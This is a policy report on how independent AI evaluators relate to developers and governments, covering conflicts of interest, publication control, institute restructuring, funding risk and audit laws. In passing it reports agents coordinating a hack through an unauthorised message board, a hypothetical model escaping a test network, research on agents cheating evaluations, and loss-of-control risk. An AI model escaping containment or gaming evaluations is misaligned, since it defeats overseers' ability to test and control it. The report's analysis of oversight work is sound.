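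The newsletter writer SE Gyges went further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argued that METR was not independent or large enough to check Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some developers' staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to turn down work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors.

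Auditing is a useful comparison, but audit firms have many more people to choose from. If an accountant once dated a client's finance director, a large firm can usually assign someone else. METR has a few dozen staff in a field where many people have worked or lived together, so strict rules about such ties are harder to follow, even though the ties are just as real. METR could still reduce some of them by renting its own office.

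Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a third accusation, by the writer Kevin Bass, that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped to fund charities that supported METR. Bass's post drew almost five million views, although Protos hadn't verified the claim. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all the shares and that he didn't personally benefit from them. METR's public list of supporters doesn't name the two charities Bass identified, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds. Even if Bass was right about the chain of donations, he would still need to show that someone in it had influenced METR's work.

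#### A tie and a bias

The marriage, the shared office and METR's hires from OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence of ties, but not of bias. Evidence of bias might be a finding that METR softened without a technical reason, a test it dropped because the result embarrassed a developer, or a pattern of more favourable judgements from staff with friends at the company. Protos described Bass as accusing METR of "curiously positive" reviews of Anthropic. That is a claim about bias, but the reviews could also be positive because the company did well.

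Ties are still a good reason to look for bias. Bak-Coleman points to medicine, where industry influence has distorted research results. Medical researchers can compare large numbers of company-funded and independent studies. AI evaluation has far fewer reports to compare, and even when METR and UK AISI tested the same OpenAI model, they measured different things. A small bias in METR's work would be very hard to detect, so the lack of proof of bias isn't strong evidence that there is none.

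METR's investigation of OpenAI offers a little evidence in its favour. METR described OpenAI's agents coordinating a hack over several days through an unauthorised message board, which reflected poorly on OpenAI. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so METR couldn't have left it out.

Bias could also work against a developer. A researcher who left after a quarrel might be too harsh, and someone with strong beliefs about AI catastrophe might see danger in an ambiguous result. The NIST staff who objected to Christiano in 2024 had a similar fear, while METR's critics in 2026 feared too much sympathy for developers. An evaluator that checked only for shares and salaries would miss both grudges and strong beliefs.

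In the most troubling case, which came to light in November, one of the evaluators on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites the disclosures in that assessment. METR kept its promise to disclose remaining conflicts, and outsiders might never have known otherwise. But the prospect of a job is a much more direct reason to please a company than an old friendship, and a federal official in the same position would have had to step aside. METR could apply that rule to its own staff and still benefit from the experience of former developer employees.

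## Who decides what gets published

Readers know about the job talks between METR's evaluator and Anthropic because METR chose to disclose them. An evaluator that works with a government often can't make such choices alone. Four other parties may be able to delay, edit or stop a result:

| Party | Source of its power | A good reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Confidentiality terms that the evaluator accepts in return for access | The result reveals a trade secret or a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet |
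| Institute | Its contract or research agreement with the evaluator, and control of its own publications | The result contains a mistake or would leak test questions |
| Ministers or the White House | Authority over the institute, which is part of the government | The government needs time to warn allies or prepare a response |
| Security officials | Secrecy laws, security clearances and, in the United States, the classified testing ordered in June 2026 | The result would help attackers or reveal what intelligence agencies know |

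An evaluator can negotiate with a developer or an institute before signing anything, but it has little influence over politicians and security officials. Political control can also speed up a release, as when Burnham asked that the letter from UK AISI's directors come out the same afternoon.

Most good reasons for withholding an evaluation result apply only to part of it or only for a limited time. An evaluator can publish a weakness once the developer has fixed it, and can report how often a model broke into a network without giving the details of the attack. Withholding a whole result permanently requires a much stronger reason, and avoiding embarrassment isn't one. But officials who cite national security often can't explain further, so outsiders can't tell whether publication would be dangerous or just embarrassing.

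### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Between those reports, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones.

CAISI had not similarly committed to publishing its tests of American models. NIST's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

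#### The executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

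The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to "nondisclosure requirements". The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing. It doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role. It covers only hacking abilities, while CAISI also works on biological and chemical dangers.

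#### The instruction to stop

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a 9 June Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models internally. In May, White House officials had already told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

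The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but didn't address the instruction in her quoted statement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the administration had stopped CAISI's assessment reports in June.

Officials had a plausible security reason for the halt, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyber-attacks. But some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and both motives could have played a part. There is little sign that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, although it may still not have wanted CAISI to publish bad results about OpenAI's models.

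The White House met its deadline for the framework at the start of August, according to Axios reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If CAISI only had to wait for the framework, the halt should have been short. But the government kept the framework secret, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were still pressing the White House about it on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

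In November, three months after the deadline, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The officials may have counted running the framework as part of "implementing" the order. If so, the halt has no obvious end date.

#### Questions from Congress

A Republican senator raised the matter weeks before the August date that the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. On 26 June, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

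The order lets the NSA director decide which models are covered, but doesn't specify who judges whether sharing assessments is "appropriate". Budd thought it also let the director decide when to share them.

Five Senate Democrats wrote on 3 August, mainly about the administration's sudden limits on access to American models. They asked for an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". Test reports could use the same format, with the main findings public and the dangerous details in a classified annex.

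In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI's reports and gave him until 1 September to reply (Khanna, 2026). Most of the letter was about Chinese propaganda. Khanna pointed out that, under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and publish the evaluations "as appropriate". The executive order uses the same phrase, which leaves officials free to publish nothing.

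#### What has appeared since

The halt wasn't complete, because CAISI and UK AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, so the assessment gave potential users some warning.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) reports that on one test, the American models produced full exploits (working attacks) in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

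Officials may have allowed this report because UK AISI was a partner, because the model was Chinese, or because the result flattered American companies. Even so, CAISI's public work had narrowed. Khanna cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship.

The Associated Press said in November that the centre had stopped publishing, but it didn't mention the Kimi K3 report. Its statement is therefore too broad where it covers the summer, though it may be right about the autumn. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings "could be altered or muted" to suit the technology industry. Such changes would be harder to detect than a halt in publishing, because readers would see a report without knowing what officials had changed.

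A developer can also publish an institute's findings in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic described attacks by both government institutes in 2025. But Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, or the developers may have left its findings out.

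Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff, assess the standard. The centres could correct a bad test, but the public still couldn't see the result and would have to trust it.

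### UK AISI's practice

UK AISI has become more open over the same period. In May 2024 it published test results without naming the models. Readers could learn roughly what leading models could do, but they couldn't use the results to check a particular company's claims.

By 2026 the AI Security Institute was naming models and giving their success rates. Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises the institute's own post. The model also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute has also named Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

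Naming GPT-6 Astra let readers check OpenAI's claims about the model against UK AISI's results. UK AISI also named the models involved in its own July accident, even though doing so embarrassed the institute as well as the developers.

These publications weaken the argument that all scores for hacking ability are too dangerous to release. An attacker can learn from a success rate that a model is useful, but not how to carry out the attack. The American government may still know of dangers that the British results don't show.

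UK AISI names American models in its own work. Its joint report with CAISI, however, named Kimi K3 but left the leading American models unnamed. A joint report usually needs both partners' approval, so the more cautious partner can limit what gets published.

An evaluator also can't assume it is entitled to the institute's usual practices. Ministers could reverse them, and some British contracts already require a supplier to get consent before disclosing confidential information. Before starting work, an evaluator should ask UK AISI to put in writing what developers may review and who has the final say over publication.

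### What to agree before testing starts

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it hands over its tests or its staff's time. It should settle four points then.

Letting a developer check a draft can make the report more accurate, because the developer may spot that the tester configured the model wrongly. But a reviewer who can comment on tone or emphasis can gradually soften a bad result. The agreement should let reviewers require changes only to correct factual errors or remove real secrets.

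Without a deadline, a reviewer can block a report by never responding. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Ninety days is a long time in AI, so a wait that long makes sense only for dangerous details, and the rest of the report should come out sooner.

If neither the evaluator nor anyone else involved may mention a test, outsiders won't know to ask for its results. The public learned from participants and journalists that NIST had withheld its 2024 red-teaming report.

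An institute might publish a summary that leaves out the most serious finding. If the evaluator can't publicly disagree, having its name on the summary makes the summary look more trustworthy than it is.

A clause covering these points could read:

The institute will give the evaluator the results of every test the evaluator helps to design or run. The evaluator may publish its findings after sending a draft to the institute and the developer. They have 10 working days to point out factual errors and mark trade secrets, classified information or details that would help someone cause serious harm, giving written reasons. If they don't reply in time, the evaluator may publish. The evaluator will correct the errors and remove the secrets and harmful details, but decides everything else. A reviewer chosen in advance will settle disagreements about what to remove. The institute or the developer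 may delay a passage about an unfixed danger by up to 90 days. Once the model is public, or six months after the test if that is sooner, the evaluator may say that the test took place, who took part and whether anyone held back a finding. If the institute or developer publishes its own account, the evaluator may say where it disagrees.

The developer also has to sign this agreement, because its separate access agreement could otherwise still block publication. A ten-working-day review is short enough to be practical. UK AISI's automated tests take up to two weeks, so testing and review could both finish within the executive order's 30 days of early access.

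#### Testing the clause on a withheld finding

Suppose a nonprofit and an institute test an unreleased model together. In 9 of 40 runs, the model escapes from the test network through a flaw in widely used software. The nonprofit sends out its draft, and the developer shows that the testers scored one run wrongly, so the nonprofit changes the figure to 8 of 40. The institute asks the nonprofit to leave out the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it, and the nonprofit agrees to wait 90 days.

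The government then orders the institute to publish nothing about the model. Under the clause, the nonprofit can still report the 20% figure when the 10 days are up and describe the flaw later. It has the evidence because the clause required the institute to share the results. Without that requirement, an institute that ran the tests on its own computers could withhold the results, and the nonprofit would have no findings to publish even though it had the right to publish them.

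The clause is much weaker if security officials classify the whole finding, because no contract can permit the nonprofit to break secrecy law. Once the model was public, the nonprofit could still say that it had taken part in a test and that the government had withheld a finding. Readers wouldn't learn what the danger was, but members of Congress or Parliament would know which result to ask for.

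Officials might classify even the existence of the test, and then the nonprofit would have to stay silent. To reduce that risk, the nonprofit could run a second test outside the government project, with its own questions, staff and access to the model. Officials would find it much harder to claim control over those results. The government could still refuse to work with the nonprofit again, so a nonprofit that relied on government money or access might decide not to publish.

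## What happens to evaluators when the government partner changes

A new minister, a smaller budget or a change of name at a government institute can affect an outside evaluator. The evaluator may lose a project or its contact at the institute, or the institute may no longer want work on the evaluator's subject. Since the start of 2025, partners of the American institute have faced more of these changes than partners of the British one.

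### The threatened cuts at NIST

At his confirmation hearing in early 2025, Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, praised NIST for having "some of the greatest scientists in the world", Fortune reported. About three weeks later, NIST faced layoffs that could have gutted US AISI, so an evaluator would have been wrong to base its plans for the year on his praise.

Threatened cuts can harm an outside partner even if nobody is laid off, because a joint project often depends on one or two people inside the institute, who may choose to leave. If the NIST researcher behind a CRADA leaves, the agreement stays in force, but there may be nobody to continue the work.

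At least one outside project went ahead after the news of the layoffs, as US AISI joined Gray Swan's red-teaming contest as a judge about six weeks later, that April. The clearest loss came at the change of administration, when NIST did not release a report written by red teamers Humane Intelligence had recruited, though even in that case the cause is uncertain.

### The rewritten consortium agreement

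In March 2025 NIST sent its partners a revised version of the consortium's cooperative research and development agreement. EMEA Tribune's copy of the WIRED article *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that the new text dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members. It also removed work on tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content. Fast Feed's summary of the article adds that the agreement put new emphasis on "putting America first".

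The consortium's stated aims have changed several times since 2023:

| Text | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| Original invitation | Research on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems" |
| Revised agreement, March 2025 | "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| Relaunch, May 2026 | Measurement techniques "to promote the development and use of AI" |
| Invitation as updated in October 2026 | Measurement techniques "to promote the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

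GovForum (2025) still carried the original wording that December. An organisation that relied on it could have offered NIST some skills that the agreement had stopped mentioning nine months earlier.

The effect of this change on each member depended on its speciality. An evaluator that tests whether a model treats racial groups differently can't easily switch to measuring political slant, because that requires different questions and judges. Evaluators that test hacking abilities had little to change. In October 2026, NIST still asked for skills in security vulnerabilities, governance and explainability, but not in safety or fairness.

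However, the new wording doesn't reliably indicate which work survived. One of the six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 looks for ways to reduce misinformation from language models, although its goal is to make the models useful for intelligence analysis. The group on chemical and biological security had evidently stopped, since NIST said it was "restarting" it. Its members lost their forum even though both administrations considered biological weapons a priority. The consortium's long inactivity probably hurt them more than the new wording did.

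The relaunch also delayed new team members. In July 2026 NIST told members that new people on their project teams couldn't take part until it had returned a signed amendment naming them, and that it would process those amendments only after finishing the current round. A small evaluator that had replaced its biosecurity specialist therefore had to wait before the new one could attend a meeting.

### New names and a vacancy at the top

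The change from US AISI to CAISI in June 2025 had less effect on partners than the surrounding politics suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the main role as "more or less the same". NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would stay within NIST. The new task list, reprinted by SSTI, a group that follows American science policy, allowed for work with outside evaluators. OpenMined signed its CRADA with the renamed centre nine months after the change.

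The centre's priorities matter more to an evaluator than its name. According to NIST, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of human control, METR's main subject, isn't among the examples. A nonprofit with a good test of hacking would interest the centre more easily than one with a theory about how agents might escape supervision. But the centre has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to METR's work, so the list doesn't exclude such subjects.

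CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent director in November. Transformer reported in July that testing continued but that the centre had little say in what the government did with the results. It appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but it had only a marginal role in that decision. An evaluator that had helped build the tests could have kept its project but lost its main reason for doing the work, which was to inform decisions.

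The name change in autumn 2026 followed a presidential order. The order instructs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law permits (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). It doesn't require changes to existing contracts or grants (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), so an evaluator with a signed agreement didn't need to renegotiate it because of the new name. A bigger risk for consortium members is that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", as NIST warns. A member that builds a team around one task group has no promise that the task group will last.

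### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press said in November 2026 that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, but an earlier report supports them. On 12 October the news site The Information said that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

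The three would report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

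Critics see a danger of political interference. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thought this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, evaluators that study those subjects would have less chance of partnering with the centre.

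Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the centre's weakness in the export-control decision was that the people deciding didn't have to listen to it. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross might at least be present when such decisions are made.

A testing institute can be close to the head of government and still speak openly, as Britain's has. Jade Leung began reporting directly to the Prime Minister in August 2025 while remaining UK AISI's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). UK AISI continued to name the models it tested and publish their results.

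But the British government announced Leung's role and named the people she answered to. With an informal arrangement, an outside partner can't easily tell who asked for a change to a project or a report. Cairncross was also among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its assessments in June. If the Commerce official's dates are correct, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre by then.

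The promised benefits are harder to find. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May carried by The Indian Express, put the centre's budget at $10 million, the same figure the AP gave in November. More money could still come, since Congress sets budgets slowly. So far, though, the evidence for interference is stronger than the evidence for extra support, and it comes mainly from the June instruction, not the reporting line itself.

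No outside evaluator in these reports says it lost a project because of the new arrangement. An evaluator in talks with the centre should still ask who will approve the work and the report, because a NIST official who signs the agreement in good faith may later have to take instructions from someone who didn't sign it.

### From safety to security in Britain

When the British government founded its institute in November 2023, it wanted tests for every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

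The change to "Security" in February 2025 narrowed that remit. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's research laboratory. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

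Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes Politico's finding that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its website as a reason for testing models. The institute had also removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability".

Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, although some early coverage, such as Invezz's *Lockstep with US?*, suggested the institute was no longer working on it. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* lists the ways AI might "undermine human control" among the institute's subjects, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took that risk seriously. The November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, which is largely about loss of control, confirms that the subject stayed in the remit.

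For METR and others working on dangerous abilities, the change was harmless or even helpful. In July 2025 DSIT signed its £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities for tests of hacking and autonomy. Evaluators of bias did worse, because they lost a possible client. The institute had once invited grant applications on such subjects, and when it dropped its focus on them, the government didn't immediately say who would take over. However, the coverage doesn't identify any project that the institute cancelled, and UK AISI's grant programme on AI's effects on society was still running in April 2025, when it announced 20 awards.

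Tender notices can be a better guide to an institute's next priorities than its name. In January 2025, DSIT listed criminal misuse among the subjects of its planned £19.5 million framework, a month before Kyle announced a criminal misuse team. Suppliers who read the notice closely could have anticipated part of this change.

Ministers' promises are less reliable. In remarks to The Times that February, quoted by Transformer, Kyle said the government would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements mandatory. In November 2026 Burnham was still only asking companies to cooperate. A nonprofit that had hired testers in 2025 to meet demand from the promised law would by then have been paying them for almost two years without such a law.

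#### More money for the institute

UK AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. If that money is meant to cover its annual budget of £66 million, it would last a little over three and a half years. In late November 2026, 10 Downing Street pointed to another £500 million in the Budget, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street didn't say how much would go to testing AI.

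A richer institute can buy more from outside evaluators, but it can also hire their staff. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI's employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It doesn't list nonprofits, so there is little sign that the institute has grown mainly by hiring from them.

Even a well-funded institute's contracts can end early. UK AISI was already the better-funded institute when DSIT put the break clause in Rethink Priorities' contract for capture-the-flag tests.

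#### The directors' letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham in a letter about self-improving systems, citing AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The directors added that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reported that signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

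All the published extracts are warnings. Neither report mentions a request from the directors for money, legal powers or access to models. Burnham, by contrast, asked companies to be open about risks and called for an international agreement under which "independent experts" could check how developers manage those risks. He also required the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to make its expertise available to other countries.

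Burnham's plans could create work for nonprofits, because a small institute can't advise many governments and test every new model by itself. But he didn't say who the independent experts would be, and he offered developers help only from UK AISI. An evaluator would be unwise to hire people based on his speech before a tender or grant appears.

### Losing 40% of an evaluator's income

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator spends £250,000 a month. One contract with a government AI security institute covers 40% of that, or £100,000, and donors cover the rest. A new minister then changes the institute's priorities, and the institute cancels the contract with three months' notice.

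The evaluator can pay everyone during the notice period. After that it is short by £100,000 a month and has to use its reserves. If it doesn't cut its spending or find new income, the time it has left is:

months left = months of notice + (reserves ÷ monthly shortfall)

With £300,000 in reserve, the evaluator has 3 + (300,000 ÷ 100,000) = 6 months. Other terms and finances would give different results:

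| Situation | Notice | Reserves | Monthly shortfall | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 months | £300,000 | £100,000 | 6 months |
| Shorter notice | 1 month | £300,000 | £100,000 | 4 months |
| Longer notice | 6 months | £300,000 | £100,000 | 9 months |
| Larger reserves | 3 months | £750,000 | £100,000 | 10.5 months |
| Two public funders, one of which leaves | 3 months | £300,000 | £50,000 | 9 months |
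| Two public funders and larger reserves | 3 months | £750,000 | £50,000 | 18 months |

If a replacement grant takes nine months to arrive, the evaluator in the original case runs out of money three months before then and is £300,000 short. It could survive by cutting £50,000 a month once the contract ends. That means losing five employees at £10,000 a month each, not counting redundancy pay. They would probably be the people who built the government's tests, so the evaluator would find it harder to win similar work later.

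Reserves help only if the evaluator is free to spend them. Money a donor gave for a particular study can't pay another team's salaries. Reserves also take time to build. An evaluator that saves 5% of its income, or £150,000 a year, would need three years to get from £300,000 to £750,000.

Having two sources of public funding protects an evaluator only if they don't depend on the same decision. A new minister could end both a contract and a grant from UK AISI, even though they appear as separate income in the accounts, and the shortfall would again be £100,000 a month. METR is better protected against this because donors provide most of its income and its public funders are in London and Brussels.

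Each extra month of notice is worth £100,000 to this evaluator, the amount it saves in eight months. It should negotiate for longer notice before it signs, perhaps by accepting a slightly lower price. The institute may not be able to agree if it has no confirmed budget for the next financial year, as with Rethink Priorities' contract of December 2024.

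## Accreditation, pooled funding and required audits

A government can give an outside evaluator a public role without signing a contract with it. It can accredit the evaluator, which means certifying that it is competent and independent. It can require developers to hire an evaluator, or appoint one as an expert for a particular investigation. It can also have developers pay into a common pool and let a neutral body assign evaluators to developers.

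The main difference between these arrangements is how much control the developer keeps:

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board | Not specified, so probably the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits required from 2028) | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The developer |
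| California's SB 813 (optional accreditation) | The client | Usually the company under assessment | The law doesn't require publication | The client; the state can also withdraw accreditation |
| EU AI Act (appointed experts) | The European Commission | Presumably the Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Proposed US clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Depends on the clearinghouse's rules | Probably the clearinghouse, by withdrawing accreditation |

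### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The companies promised four layers of checks. The first two are internal controls on what models can do and a team to make sure the controls work. Each company also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent board committee receive the reports, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

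The accord isn't legally enforceable. It says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Congress is separately considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent third-party evaluation.

On 3 December the White House met the companies and announced some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

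- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies therefore had four weeks to hire an auditor, and the auditor could start a month before there were agreed minimum standards to check against. An experienced evaluator could use that month to influence the standards, but a less experienced one might accept whatever the company wrote.

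Neither the accord nor the December announcement, as reported, sets rules for who qualifies as an auditor. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could keep its promise by hiring a nonprofit, a security company or an accounting firm. The accord also doesn't mention CAISI, although making agreements with developers and evaluators is part of CAISI's job.

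The accord calls for the auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that the monitoring software raises alarms correctly without testing how dangerous the model is. The December wording about monitoring "model safety" sounds broader, but the White House hasn't explained whether it adds anything.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls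 that a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to hire an independent third party for an audit every year. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets this definition, whichever is later.

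The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Because payment is optional, METR could in principle do an audit and keep its rule against taking developers' money. But METR does accept free use of developers' models, and the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether free use counts.

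The state doesn't accredit auditors, and the audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing one that wrote a critical report. A ban on fees that depend on the result therefore removes only the most direct pressure on auditors, because a developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire a more lenient auditor next year.

#### What the auditor checks

The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from events such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

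The audit covers the company's procedures. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test models, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without copies would find it much harder to defend a disputed finding later.

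The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. If the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic had been working on an Illinois audit, the report would have had to disclose that conflict, but the Act wouldn't have required the evaluator to step aside.

#### Who sees the result

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each kind of redaction and justify it where this can be done safely.

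The officials can ask for access to the report, but that access is also "subject to the redactions". The Act protects officials' unredacted copies of audit reports from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to get some. It is unclear how the state would get one from an unwilling developer.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

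Illinois could eventually let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, if the federal requirements for audits and incident reporting were at least as strict. The White House accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary and none of its four commitments is to report incidents.

### California accredits but doesn't require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The state recorded it as law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

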